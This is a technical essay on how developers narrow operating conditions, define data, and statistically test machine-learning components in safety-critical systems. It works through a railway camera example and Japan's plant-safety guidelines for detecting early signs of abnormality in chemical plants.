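# Repeated Data Definition and Statistical Evaluation to Establish the Scope of Assurance of Machine-Learning Components

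## Why data cannot cover every operating condition, and what developers do instead

A machine-learning component is the part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from data. The system may be a chemical plant, a car or an aircraft, and most of it is still conventional hardware and software. The component does one job, such as finding people in a camera image or estimating the remaining thickness of a pipe wall. Developers build it by collecting examples, usually labelled with the right answers, and running an algorithm that adjusts the component's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those answers. They then test it on examples they did not use for training.

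A machine-learning component's scope of assurance is the stated range of conditions and events for which evidence supports a claim about its performance. Developers rarely settle this range on the first attempt. They choose something for the component to detect, limit the conditions under which it must detect it, collect data for those conditions and test the component. If the evidence doesn't support the claim, they change the data, the component or the claim, and test again.

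### Behaviour that comes from examples

Engineers can write a complete rule for a pressure valve that must open above a certain pressure and stay shut below it. A tester can then try values on either side of the limit. No comparable rule exists for "person in the image". In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a working group of aircraft, rail and car companies, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) tried to define "pedestrian". The dictionary definition, a person going on foot, leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but "person" is then defined as "human", and the chain of definitions never reaches anything a program could check against pixels. The working group concluded that the data set is part of the specification, so it has to meet the standards engineers apply to written requirements, including correctness, completeness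 and consistency.

Faults in machine-learning components also differ from those in conventional software. Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that when an image classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, nobody can find the line of code that caused the error. Developers can retrain the classifier, but they cannot correct that one mistake without affecting its other behaviour. How often the component fails, and on which inputs, therefore matters more than any single failed test.

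According to the US National Academies study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), data specify what a component should do, but nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so the specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the smoothness assumption that an input between known examples should get an answer between theirs. The study adds that some learning algorithms have trouble meeting this assumption.

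### Why complete collection fails

Combinations multiply. Take an invented example, a camera component that looks for people on a railway track. Its developers list the operating conditions, meaning the circumstances of use that can affect performance, and describe them with ten attributes: light, precipitation, season, track curvature, train speed, state of the lens, distance to the person, posture, clothing and background. An attribute is a named variable with a list or range of values. Distance and speed vary continuously, so the developers first cut them into bands. If every attribute has four values, the number of condition combinations (one value from each attribute, taken together) is

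4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

An eleventh attribute would raise the number of combinations to more than four million, and the list of attributes may itself be incomplete. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists factors that matter for validating self-driving cars and concedes that any such list is unlikely to be complete. Equipment faults add further conditions that the component may meet. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) distinguishes a fly on the lens, which is part of the environment, from a cracked lens, which is a failure elsewhere in the system.

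Dangerous events are rare, which makes data on them hard to collect. Suppose that someone steps onto the monitored stretch of track once in 10,000 hours of operation. Recording 299 such events, a number used again below, would take about three million hours, or some 340 years with one camera. Delseny and colleagues therefore call it intractable in practice to estimate the probability of rare events by counting repeated trials. Developers can, and often must, stage or simulate the event. They then have to show that the artificial examples resemble real ones closely enough, which Ashmore and colleagues list among the open problems. Rarity also affects training. Learning algorithms usually minimise the average error, and the National Academies warn that they do so partly by sacrificing accuracy on uncommon cases to improve it on common ones.

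Operating conditions also change. A data set that matched a plant last year may not match it after a new raw material arrives or a sensor ages. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, note that data "might change overnight". The mix of cases can shift even when nothing new appears. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital for military veterans, where cases that used to be rare are common. The National Academies study also calls roads and hospitals open worlds, in which new kinds of vehicle or disease appear within the range that the designers intended. Collecting more data beforehand cannot cover these, because they do not exist yet.

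### What a clean run of tests supports

Statistical evaluation means estimating error rates from test data, with a stated confidence, and checking whether the data represent the defined range. In the simplest form, which Wiesbrock also takes as his starting point, each test is a trial that the component either passes or fails. Let p be its true, unknown failure rate. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run is improbable. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would occur only 5% of the time:

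upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 299 this comes to 0.997%, so 299 tests without a failure support the claim "at most 1%". With 298 tests, the bound is just above 1%. The 95% describes the method, not the particular component. A component that fails at least 1% of the time would pass all 299 tests in at most one attempt out of twenty. The required n is roughly three divided by the failure rate that the developers want to claim.

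The formula is short, and its assumptions carry most of the weight.

Test samples can easily fail to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 299 frames in about ten seconds, but because they all show the same person in the same light, they are closer to one test than to 299.

The tests must also represent the range that the claim covers. Wiesbrock illustrates this with an imaginary classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows how accurate the classifier will be in use, because that depends on the proportion of cats and dogs it encounters there.

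The component must stay the same throughout, because tests passed before retraining apply only to the old version. Someone must judge each result correctly. The developers also must not have tuned the component on the test data, and each time they reuse that data, the bound weakens further.

Requiring zero failures can lead developers to reject a good component. A component with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only about a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. A single failure in 299 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to roughly 1.6%. Wiesbrock gives a sample-size formula for developers who want to limit the risks of rejecting a good component and accepting a bad one. With a 5% risk of each, a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, they need about 3,130 tests. The figure of 299 is a minimum for developers who expect almost no failures.

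If the 299 tests are drawn at random from the whole range, the 1% bound applies to the average over that range, which can conceal a condition in which the component never works. Suppose heavy snow accounts for 0.5% of use and the camera component misses everyone in it. The component could still pass all 299 tests if none of them included snow, which has about a 22% chance of happening.

Testing each combination of conditions separately would reveal the problem with snow, but the railway example has 1,048,576 combinations. At 299 tests each, that is about 314 million tests.

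### Narrowing the range

Verifying a machine-learning component requires, at the least, training and test data that cover all relevant operating conditions. Mattioli and colleagues, writing for a French industrial research programme, say that engineers generally make this manageable by restricting the environment to a subset of the situations that a human operator could handle. The set of conditions under which a system or component is designed to work is called its operational design domain, a term from automated driving. The widely used wording in SAE J3016, an industry standard for driving automation, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of particular road features. DGITM (2022), a French government transport directorate, traces that wording to a 2016 definition from the US Department of Transportation.

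A component's scope of assurance can be narrower than its operational design domain, because it includes only the conditions supported by evidence rather than all those the developer intends the component to handle. For example, if a manufacturer designs a camera component for day and night but has adequate test results only for the day, night is within the design domain but outside the scope of assurance.

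In the railway example, the developers might fix six of the ten attributes: daylight, no precipitation, summer, straight track, low speed and a clean lens. Distance, posture, clothing and background still vary. That leaves 4⁴ = 256 combinations, which require 256 × 299 = 76,544 tests. The first column of the table gives the failure rate the developers want to rule out in each combination, and the others give the number of tests without a failure they need.

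| Claimed limit on the failure rate | One combination | 256 combinations | 1,048,576 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 76,544 | about 314 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 766,720 | about 3.1 billion |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 7.7 million | about 31 billion |

A team with a test track or a good archive could manage 76,544 tests. These would support 256 separate claims, each at 95% confidence, but if every true failure rate were exactly 1%, about 13 of the 256 combinations would still pass by luck. A developer who wants 95% confidence that all 256 claims are true needs 850 tests without a failure for each combination, or 217,600 in total. That is still feasible, but a similar programme for a million combinations would not be. A 1% limit is also loose for a safety function. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that must detect a person on the tracks 99.9999% of the time. Supporting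 even a single claim of that kind, averaged over all combinations, would take about three million tests without a failure.

Narrowing achieves this but makes the component less useful. The 256 combinations are one in 4,096 of the original set. They may account for a much larger share of actual operation, since trains run on dry summer days, but the component no longer helps at night or in rain, when a driver would most want it to. Narrowing also works only if someone can tell, during operation, whether the restrictions hold. A limit on train speed is easy to enforce, but a limit on the contrast between clothing and background is hard to enforce unless another instrument can measure that contrast.

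### Pairwise coverage

Software testers have a way to deal with combinations that needs much less data. Coverage is the degree to which the data contain the combinations of conditions that developers require. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a family of coverage measures, each of which is the fraction of all valid combinations of t attribute values that appear in the data. A data set has full pairwise coverage (t = 2) when every valid pair of values from two different attributes occurs together at least once, such as "dusk" with "dark clothing" or "wet snow" with "lying down".

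Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 value pairs, for a total of 720. Each test contains 45 of these value pairs, one for each pair of attributes, so at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests are necessary. Ten attributes actually need more than 16 tests, because 16 can cover every value pair for at most five attributes of four values each, but the number needed is still tiny compared with a million.

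Pairwise coverage needs few tests, which makes it a good check on variety. It can show a team, before they run any tests, that they have no example of "dusk" with "lying down". But a handful of tests chosen to contain every pair reveals very little about how often the component fails. Even if the component passed 16 tests drawn at random, the upper bound on its failure rate would fall only to 17%. Pairwise tests are not drawn at random and give rare combinations the same weight as common ones, which is why Wiesbrock rejects combinatorial test sets as a basis for accuracy claims. The standard also does not require combinations of three attributes. A component might fail only when low sun, a wet lens and dark clothing coincide. The three attributes involved have 64 combinations, and a set of 30 tests can contain at most 30 of them.

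Data can cover most of a range of operating conditions without matching how often each condition is expected to occur. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examined simulation data for a neural network that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. They divided the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, from 2,800 feet below to 2,800 feet above, into 100 bins. Data fell into 89.65% of the bins, but most of it lay within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution was much broader. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was 1.04, and the researchers treat 0.5 or more as a failure.

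That verdict calls for some caution because the researchers took the expected distribution from expert judgement, not recorded flights, and the simulations were originally run for a different purpose. The same data also rated "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. The result shows that data can nearly fill its bins and still have badly skewed proportions, and that the rating depends on the measure used. It does not establish that the collision-avoidance network is unsafe at large altitude differences.

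According to Stefani and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency anticipates pairwise coverage in its guidance. The agency also asks for data that follow the distribution prescribed for the design domain, but does not set numerical thresholds for how closely the data must match it.

### The loop, step by step

None of these works sets out the whole procedure under one name. Mattioli and colleagues describe restricting the environment and specifying data by attributes, Stefani and colleagues describe a cycle for checking coverage, and Ashmore and colleagues describe returning to data collection or training after a failed test. Two steps, starting from one narrow target event and narrowing the range again after a failure, are inferred from how these parts fit together. The steps follow in order.

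1. Choose the target event, the specific thing that the component must detect, predict or judge. "Obstacle" is too vague to test. "An adult on or between the rails, within 200 metres" gives the people who label the data something to agree on.

2. Narrow the operating conditions. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), an extract from Koopman and Fratrik's paper, asks for the expected distribution of conditions and for an explicit line between those that are rare but inside the range, such as toll booths and police stops, and those that lie outside it. Without that line, a team can quietly reclassify any awkward failure as somebody else's problem.

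3. Write the data definition: the attributes, their values, the sources of the data, the rules for labels and the quantity for each part of the range. The National Academies suggest a round of exploratory collection first. By plotting accuracy against the amount of training data, developers can estimate how much more they need to reach a target.

4. Collect and label the data. The National Academies want a separate team to define and gather the test data, so that an oversight in the training data does not reappear unnoticed in the test.

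5. Check coverage. Stefani and colleagues compare the distribution of each attribute with its target before they look at combinations, because data added to correct a distribution change the mixture of combinations and would make an earlier check obsolete. Developers can also look for large regions that contain no data at all, as Ashmore and colleagues recommend.

6. Test the component against a limit on the failure rate that the team fixed beforehand, for each combination or group of combinations that the claim mentions.

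7. Decide. If the evidence supports the claim, the range becomes the scope of assurance. If it does not, the team collects more data, retrains the component or narrows the range again, and returns to the step that the change affects.

The right remedy depends on why the tests fell short. If the component had no failures but the test run was too short, developers need only more test data. If accuracy is still rising as the training set grows, more training data will probably help. If accuracy has levelled off, the cause may be noisy sensors or inconsistent labels, and the National Academies advise engineers to trace such problems before collecting more data. Some uncertainty cannot be removed; a camera, for example, cannot see around a corner. When failures cluster under a condition that nobody can fix, such as glare, developers can legitimately exclude that condition from the operating range.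 But excluding failures they have just seen will always make the remaining results look clean, so they need fresh test data to support the narrower claim.

The same caution applies to conditions that the team does not understand. Delseny and colleagues write that the use of the model must be restricted if the operational design domain is not fully known. They also point out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The loop cannot remove that limit, but developers can use it to keep the claim within the part of the range where they know the distribution or can defend an assumption about it.

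### Inputs from outside the accepted range

Even after developers narrow the claim they make for a component, it can still receive inputs in use that lie outside its scope of assurance. These are called out-of-range inputs. For example, if a railway component has evidence only for dry days, its camera will still send it images when it rains. The component usually produces an answer anyway, often one that looks no different from its other answers.

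The surrounding system therefore has to recognise the situation and stop relying on that answer. It might hand the decision to a person, slow the train, or fall back on a conventional sensor. Delseny and colleagues describe this as nested areas. The component delivers the expected service in the innermost area and still copes in a margin around it. In the next area, the component fails but other mechanisms keep the whole system safe. In the outermost area, the system fails too. Tests of the component alone establish nothing about the outer areas, which depend on the design of the surrounding system.

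Recognising an out-of-range input is itself difficult. The National Academies describe a driver-assistance system for freeways, daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm the road, but the system has to use a camera to assess light and fog, and if it does this with machine learning, it will sometimes be wrong. Detecting unfamiliar objects is also hard because a network learns only the features its training task required and may miss the one feature that makes a new object different. Engineers can withhold some known objects from training and measure how many the detector catches, but the National Academies acknowledge that nobody can test before deployment whether those objects resemble the new ones the system will encounter.

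When the system detects something new, developers can use it to begin another round of data definition and evaluation. The National Academies treat this outer loop as a requirement in open worlds. Engineers characterise the novelty, collect training and test data for it, and retrain the component. The scope of assurance stays the same until the new tests support a wider claim, and the fallback continues to handle conditions outside that scope.

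## Detecting early signs of abnormality in a chemical plant

Chemical plants and refineries have safety systems that do not depend on machine learning, such as interlocks that stop a pump or close a valve when a pressure passes a fixed limit. A machine-learning component that looks for early signs of abnormality works alongside these systems, so its developers can take them into account when they decide how much the component has to guarantee. They can reduce that guarantee by narrowing the operating conditions, as in the railway example, or by giving the component less responsibility.

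Japanese companies can find both in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). The council consists of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. It published the first edition in November 2020 and the second in March 2021. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the council clarified in the second edition how the method relates to conventional risk analysis, and added answers to common questions and seven examples from companies.

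The ministries were responding to ageing plants and a shortage of safety staff. Trials had suggested that machine learning could detect slight abnormalities in data from large numbers of sensors, but vendors and plant owners had no agreed way to show that it was reliable. One owner told the Liaison Council's interviewers that the company could entrust only unimportant equipment to AI, and that such equipment might not need inspecting at all. The guideline does not relax any legal duty, but it has some official weight. A 2020 notice under Japan's High Pressure Gas Safety Act allows AI in certain inspections and requires companies to consider safety by consulting documents of this kind.

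### Three layers of quality

The ministries took their method from the first edition of the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, which Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) published in 2020 for all industries. AIST divides quality into three layers. Quality in use is what the whole system must achieve for its users. External quality is what the component's output must achieve to make that possible. Internal quality covers what developers must get right in the data, the model, the software and its upkeep.

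The Liaison Council applies these layers to five uses of machine learning in plants, one of which is detecting early signs of abnormality. The component reads process data and alerts an operator to trouble 20 minutes to a few days before it would otherwise become apparent. Without the component, operators read a number of sensors several times a day and judge from experience whether something is about to go wrong. Even when nobody is hurt, restarting a plant after an unexpected shutdown is very expensive. With enough warning, operators can stop the plant by the normal procedure and repair the affected part.

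Operators need the system to detect coming abnormalities correctly under varied conditions, to identify where they are and how serious they are, and to do so early enough for someone to act. They also need it not to raise so many alarms that checking them takes up the day. The council translates each need into a target for the component:

- miss as few real abnormalities as possible,
- make as few mistakes as possible about location, severity and the related variables,
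- detect an abnormality by a predetermined time,
- keep false alarms below a certain level.

The council classes the first three as "risk avoidance", AIST's term for safety, and the limit on false alarms as "performance".

None of these targets contains a number. The council leaves numerical targets to the plant owner and the vendor, who can agree on them once they know what data they have and how well the component learns. It also tells companies not to aim for "zero errors", because machine learning cannot in principle be expected to reach 100% accuracy. That is realistic, but a test cannot confirm or refute "as few as possible". Somebody has to replace the phrase with a limit before the component can have a scope of assurance.

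AIST divides internal quality into eight parts, four of which concern data. Developers first analyse the conditions the component will meet, then choose the combinations of conditions ("cases") for which they need data. These two steps produce the data definition. Developers then check that every chosen case has enough data (coverage of datasets) and that cases appear about as often in the data as in operation (uniformity). The other four parts are correct answers on the available data, stable answers on similar inputs, reliable software, and maintenance of these qualities during operation.

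Improving coverage can make a data set less uniform. Suppose a plant spends 0.1% of its time in one kind of start-up. A data set of 10,000 hours that mirrors actual operation would contain ten hours of that start-up, which may be too little for training or testing. Adding a hundred more hours would improve coverage, but the start-up would then be about eleven times as common in the data as in actual operation. The council tells developers to balance coverage and uniformity, and to consider emphasising rare but risky cases in training when they have too little data.

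### How possible damage determines the data requirements

How strictly developers must follow these rules depends on the damage a wrong output could cause. The Liaison Council expresses the required safety as an AI safety level (AISL) of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. Developers determine the level by combining the worst possible damage with the chance that a person would catch the error.

| Worst damage from a wrong output | Output acts directly on the plant | A person checks the output before acting | Output is only supplementary information |
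|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment |
| Injury that needs medical attention, or direct damage of 10 million yen or more | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment | 0.2 |
| A scratch, or direct damage below 10 million yen | Full safety assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, if the people at risk could easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
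| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full safety assessment follows the international standards for conventional safety equipment, which grade safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. The council does not allow a machine-learning component to perform a safety function at SIL 2 or above, so a company that gets such a result has to redesign the system, for instance by adding independent protection or giving people a larger part in the decision. A function at SIL 1 is assigned AISL 1. The lower AISLs have decimal numbers because they all fall below SIL 1, where the conventional standards impose no special requirements. AIST subdivided this range because machine learning, unlike ordinary software, has no established quality control.

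Developers may lower the level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1, if a separate mechanism built to the conventional standards constantly monitors the component's output and limits or overrides it.

Performance has its own scale, the AI performance level (AIPL). Level 2 applies when a contract or the system's operation requires certain performance, or when the performance demanded is high. Level 1 means best effort, and level 0 means the project has not yet set a target. The stricter of the safety and performance demands determines how thoroughly developers must work on the data, except for uniformity, which has separate levels for safety and performance.

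| Internal quality | Required for | Choice of condition combinations | Check of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | AISL 0.1 or AIPL 1 | Cases for each major risk factor and for serious combinations | Look for bias in sources and sampling; confirm that each case has enough data |
| Level 2 | AISL 0.2 or AIPL 2 | In principle, pairwise coverage of particularly important risk factors | Also estimate how often each case occurs and compare the data with that estimate |
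| Level 3 | AISL 1 | A coverage standard chosen on engineering grounds, possibly covering triples of values | Also measure coverage within each case |

Levels 1 and 2 differ substantially, and the council's own example wrongly places the abnormality detector at Level 1. The executive summary provisionally assigns the detector AISL 0.1 and AIPL 1, which together require only Level 1. In the detailed use case, however, an operator checks the component's judgement, and no mechanism corrects its output. Under those conditions, the table gives an AISL of 0 or 0.2, or requires a full safety assessment. A full assessment that starts from the table can only lead to 0.2, 1 or a redesign, so the detector cannot be assigned 0.1 either way. The council leaves the real level to each plant, so the mistake does not undermine the method, but a team that copied the example for a detector that belongs at 0.2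 would skip pairwise coverage.

To meet a level, a company must fulfill each requirement on the council's checklist or explain why it does not apply. A completed checklist is mostly evidence of how carefully people worked. Careful work makes a good result more likely, but two teams can complete the same checklist and have very different miss rates, so the council also requires sufficient testing. The plant owner and the vendor carry out the assessment themselves, and it covers one component in one plant. A second plant has to repeat it, even if it installs a component that is already trained.

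### Choosing the abnormality and listing the conditions

The loop begins with the target event. The Liaison Council tells developers to specify the type and location of the abnormality, since these affect which condition combinations and data they need. The Council does not choose an event, so suppose the target is a developing leak in the seal of one feed pump. Developers then know which sensors matter and can search the maintenance records for past examples, neither of which would be possible if the target were "anything unusual in the plant".

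Next come the operating conditions. The council's checklist includes season, weather, time of day, temperature, the type and composition of the product, and whether the plant is starting up or running normally. For abnormality detection, it adds production load and production lot. It also warns that data can look different immediately after maintenance. For the pump, developers might write down the following attributes:

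| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Season | Spring, summer, autumn, winter |
| Production load | Low, normal, high |
| State of the plant | Start-up, steady operation, shutdown |
| Raw material | Type A, type B |
| Time since pump maintenance | Less than a week, a week or more |

These give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 condition combinations, and 12 well-chosen ones are enough for pairwise coverage. The whole plant would need many more attributes.

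Plant engineers then review the list. The council asks them to judge whether the analysis covers all the plant's operating conditions, whether the attributes capture the risk factors, whether the data come from the right source, and whether the test data contain bias. Engineers can remove impossible combinations, such as high load during the first minutes of a start-up, and add conditions that a data scientist would not think of, such as a standby pump that runs only when the main one is under repair. Because the review relies on what people at the plant already know, it offers less protection against a new raw material or an unfamiliar type of fault.

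At Level 2, developers also need a systematic analysis of what could go wrong. They can reuse an existing one, such as a fault tree, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could cause it. The analysis gives developers a second source of conditions that doesn't depend on what the engineers remembered during the review.

### Learning from normal operation

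Few plants have recorded enough serious abnormalities to train a component to recognize each kind. The model in the Liaison Council's use case therefore learns only normal operation and treats any deviation from it as a sign of abnormality.

For example, the current drawn by a pump's motor normally rises with the pump's flow. A conventional alarm checks each reading against a fixed limit, so it does not sound when the current is high and the flow is low but both are within their limits. A component that has learned how the two move together can recognise this combination as abnormal. It calculates how far the latest readings lie from the normal pattern and raises an alert when this distance passes a threshold.

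The council describes a power plant that uses this approach. The operating company already monitored upper and lower limits, but equipment still stopped unexpectedly. The company then trained a model on data from normal operation. The system now graphs how abnormal the readings are and shows which variables contribute most. In the council's diagram, the signs appear three days before the fault. The council presents the case as an illustration and does not report how many faults were tested or how many false alarms occurred.

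Because the component learns this way, the council asks for exhaustive sampling of normal operation but does not require the training data to cover every abnormality. The component has to detect that the pump has stopped behaving normally, but it does not have to recognize a leaking seal. It needs examples of every normal state because it has no other way to distinguish an unusual but normal state from an abnormal one.

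A gap in the normal data can cause false alarms or missed faults. If the archive contains no winter start-ups, a component that draws a tight boundary around its data will raise a false alarm at the first one. A component whose boundary is loose enough to include winter start-ups may also miss faults that occur during them. The council warns that detection may be less accurate wherever normal data are sparse, and asks for samples from day and night, different seasons, and steady and unsteady operation.

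The data must also actually be normal. The council wants a qualified expert to confirm this, because a component trained on two weeks of readings from an unnoticed leak would classify the leak as normal, and adding more data of the same kind would make the mistake worse.

Developers still need abnormal data for testing, because normal data can show how often the component raises false alarms but not how many faults it misses. For example, the component will miss a leak that develops so slowly that the readings stay inside the learned boundary, no matter how complete the record of normal operation is. The council expects there to be too few recorded events, so it has developers add simulated ones after checking that the simulator is valid. In the checklist, it also acknowledges that covering abnormal conditions exhaustively in the test data is difficult.

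What counts as normal also changes. According to the council, sunlight and wind direction can have a particularly large effect on machine-learning components in chemical plants, so removing a neighbouring piece of equipment can affect a component even if the equipment it monitors is untouched. Equipment also ages, and it ages faster under heavy load. The council wants developers to plan regular accuracy checks with this in mind, and to check and retune the component after every major repair. The evidence for its scope of assurance therefore depends on the latest check.

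### When the data are too thin

Some cases will lack data however carefully developers plan. The Liaison Council adopts AIST's rule for these cases unchanged. Developers may relax the coverage standard, but they must record what they left unchecked and test each unchecked item individually against the original standard when they test the complete system.

Suppose the data definition requires 20 winter start-ups and the archive has two. The developers lower the requirement for that case and train the component, but they also record that winter start-ups need a separate check. When they later test the whole system, they judge its behavior during winter start-ups by the standard they originally set.

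This stops a team from dropping an inconvenient requirement without saying so. It also means the requirement is assessed on the complete system, which is more suitable because the operator and interlocks may cope with a start-up that the component cannot judge. But system testing still requires winter start-ups to test on. If the plant starts up once each winter, the engineers need a simulation they can trust, a deliberately staged start-up, or several winters to collect data.

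If none of these is available, the cautious course is to leave winter start-ups out of the scope of assurance and have operators watch the pump themselves then. The council tells developers to identify, at the beginning of a project, situations that the component will not handle. Adding a case to that list later is a natural extension, though the council does not state it as the next step.

The council is more explicit about going back after a failed test. If testing shows that the component raises too many false alarms, for example, it advises the team to return to an earlier phase, find out why, and work forward again. It draws development as phases with arrows leading back between them. This resembles the loop of data definition and evaluation, but the council gives no rule for when a team should narrow the operating conditions instead of improving the model, and it does not say how many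 detected events are enough. It asks developers to keep training and validation data separate, including when they retrain. With very few recorded faults, though, they will probably have to judge every new version on the same ones.

### Two examples from industry

Two of the seven company examples concern abnormality detection. They appear in the Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), which condenses fuller records that the ministries published separately.

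Chiyoda Corporation, an engineering company, worked with the refiner Seibu Oil on a system to detect early signs of abnormality. Existing diagnostic tools could hardly detect a problem before equipment began to fail, and they raised some false alarms. When an alarm sounded, only experienced operators could tell whether the process or an instrument was at fault. The new system combines maintenance data, such as vibration and valve opening, with pressure, temperature, flow and other operating data. Its machine-learning component uses these data to predict what a chosen sensor should read, then estimates how abnormal the situation is and which part of the process is affected.

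The summary lists this as supervised regression, meaning that the component learns to predict a number from examples with known answers. The use case in the guideline has no such answers, but the two approaches may differ less in practice than their names suggest. The known answers here are past sensor readings, which a plant records all the time, so developers would not need labelled faults. A growing gap between the predicted and actual readings would be the obvious sign of trouble, although the summary does not describe that step.

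JGC Japan Corporation, another engineering company, chose a narrower target event, abnormal corrosion in piping. Engineers did not know how fluctuations in operating data affected the corrosion rate. JGC's component, trained on past measurements, predicts this rate from variables such as flow, pressure, temperature and acidity. This example also draws on the guideline's use case for predicting pipe wall thickness. Underestimating the corrosion rate is the dangerous error, because the pipe wall would then be thinner than the engineers think. JGC keeps its existing corrosion calculation as a separate check on the component.

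The companies did not classify their targets in the same way.

| What the component must do | Use case in the guideline | Chiyoda and Seibu Oil | JGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid missing a dangerous condition | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Warn early enough | Safety | Performance | Safety |
| Identify the location or cause | Safety | Performance | Safety |
| Limit false alarms | Performance | Performance | Performance |

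The council lets each team decide whether a target serves safety or productivity. A warning that arrives too late for anyone to act is no more useful than a missed one, but if a team counts timing as performance, the damage from a late warning no longer affects the safety level.

The summary gives no error rates or numbers of recorded faults, and it doesn't describe repeated rounds of data collection and testing. Even JGC's required warning time appears as a blank circle followed by "hours in advance". Benefits such as fewer failures and a lighter workload are therefore only the companies' expectations. Both examples show how to set up an assessment for a real plant, but neither provides evidence of how well its component works.

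### What twelve detected events would establish

An invented result shows how far a small record can go. Suppose the pump's maintenance history contains 12 seal leaks. The developers keep them all out of training, fix the alarm threshold beforehand, and find that the component detects every one in time. By the zero-failure formula, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%.

The component may be excellent, but the test cannot rule out that it misses one leak in five. If it had missed one of the 12 leaks, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 34%.

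For comparison, SIL 1 corresponds to a failure in between 1% and 10% of the situations in which a rarely used safety function has to act. The Liaison Council suggests this range as a possible reference for companies setting numerical targets. To support a limit of 10% through testing alone, the component would have to detect 29 leaks without a miss, and for 1% it would have to detect 299. The council adds that the standards prescribe development methods for software rather than require a measured failure probability, because such a probability is hard to specify. This is a reason to accept other kinds of evidence alongside the test, but it does not reduce the 22%.

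The figure also assumes that the 12 events are independent examples of the same thing. If the records contained seven seal leaks, three fouled heat exchangers and two sticking valves, the separate bounds would be about 35%, 63% and 78%. Specifying the type and location of the abnormality, or the operating conditions, makes a claim clearer but leaves fewer events to support it. If all 12 leaks developed in steady operation, the test doesn't measure how well leaks are detected during start-ups.

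Developers can simulate as many events as they want, so they could feasibly test the component on 299 simulated leaks without a miss. That result would support a 1% limit only for simulated leaks, and early signs are hard to simulate because they are faint. At a minimum, the council expects the component to recognise the few recorded events and simulated situations that are "clearly abnormal". These are the easier cases, and a component that recognises them all can still react too late to a leak that begins as a slight change in vibration.

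A miss rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, because developers can catch all 12 leaks by setting the threshold so low that the alarm sounds constantly. Normal operation provides plenty of data for measuring false alarms. If the component makes one judgement a minute, it makes 525,600 a year, and if 0.1% of these are false alarms, operators receive about 526 of them. With one real leak a year, they would have to check more than 500 false alarms for each real leak. They would have less to check if several alerts had the same cause, but even a small false alarm rate can be a nuisance to operators.

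### Whether other safeguards justify a smaller claim

The Liaison Council assumes that a machine-learning component can hardly ensure a high level of safety alone, so it wants companies to rely mostly on other safeguards. In the abnormality use case, interlocks protect the plant whatever the component does, and an operator checks an alert before changing anything. The component therefore needs less accuracy than it would if it controlled the plant itself. This is the Council's answer to the objection that 22% is far too high for a safety system.

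Suppose the interlock fails in one out of 100 dangerous situations and the component misses 22 out of 100. If the two fail independently and operators act correctly on every alert, both safeguards fail in 0.22 out of 100 situations, or about one in 450. Even a component that missed everything would leave the plant no less safe than before, provided that everything else stayed the same. Developers can therefore claim a modest detection rate for the component and still make a stronger safety claim for the plant as a whole.

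The argument depends on the safeguards being independent. If the interlock and the component read the same faulty pressure sensor, they can fail together, and multiplying their failure rates gives a combined rate that is far too low. The council partly anticipates this by counting a safety system as independent only if it works regardless of the component's input, processing and output. It also lets a company take credit for such a system only if engineers have confirmed its reliability by conventional methods. These conditions are sound, but in a real plant someone has to trace the wiring to see whether they hold.

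The human check is weaker than the table of safety levels suggests. An operator can look at the readings and dismiss a false alarm, but a missed leak produces no alert to check. The operator will notice it only by continuing to watch the sensors and patrol the plant. Yet in the Liaison Council's summary, Chiyoda and Seibu Oil list less frequent operator patrols among the benefits of their system. A company cannot count patrols as protection against the component's misses and then use the component as a reason to cut them. Frequent false alarms also weaken the check, since an operator who has dismissed 500 of them may not look closely at the next.

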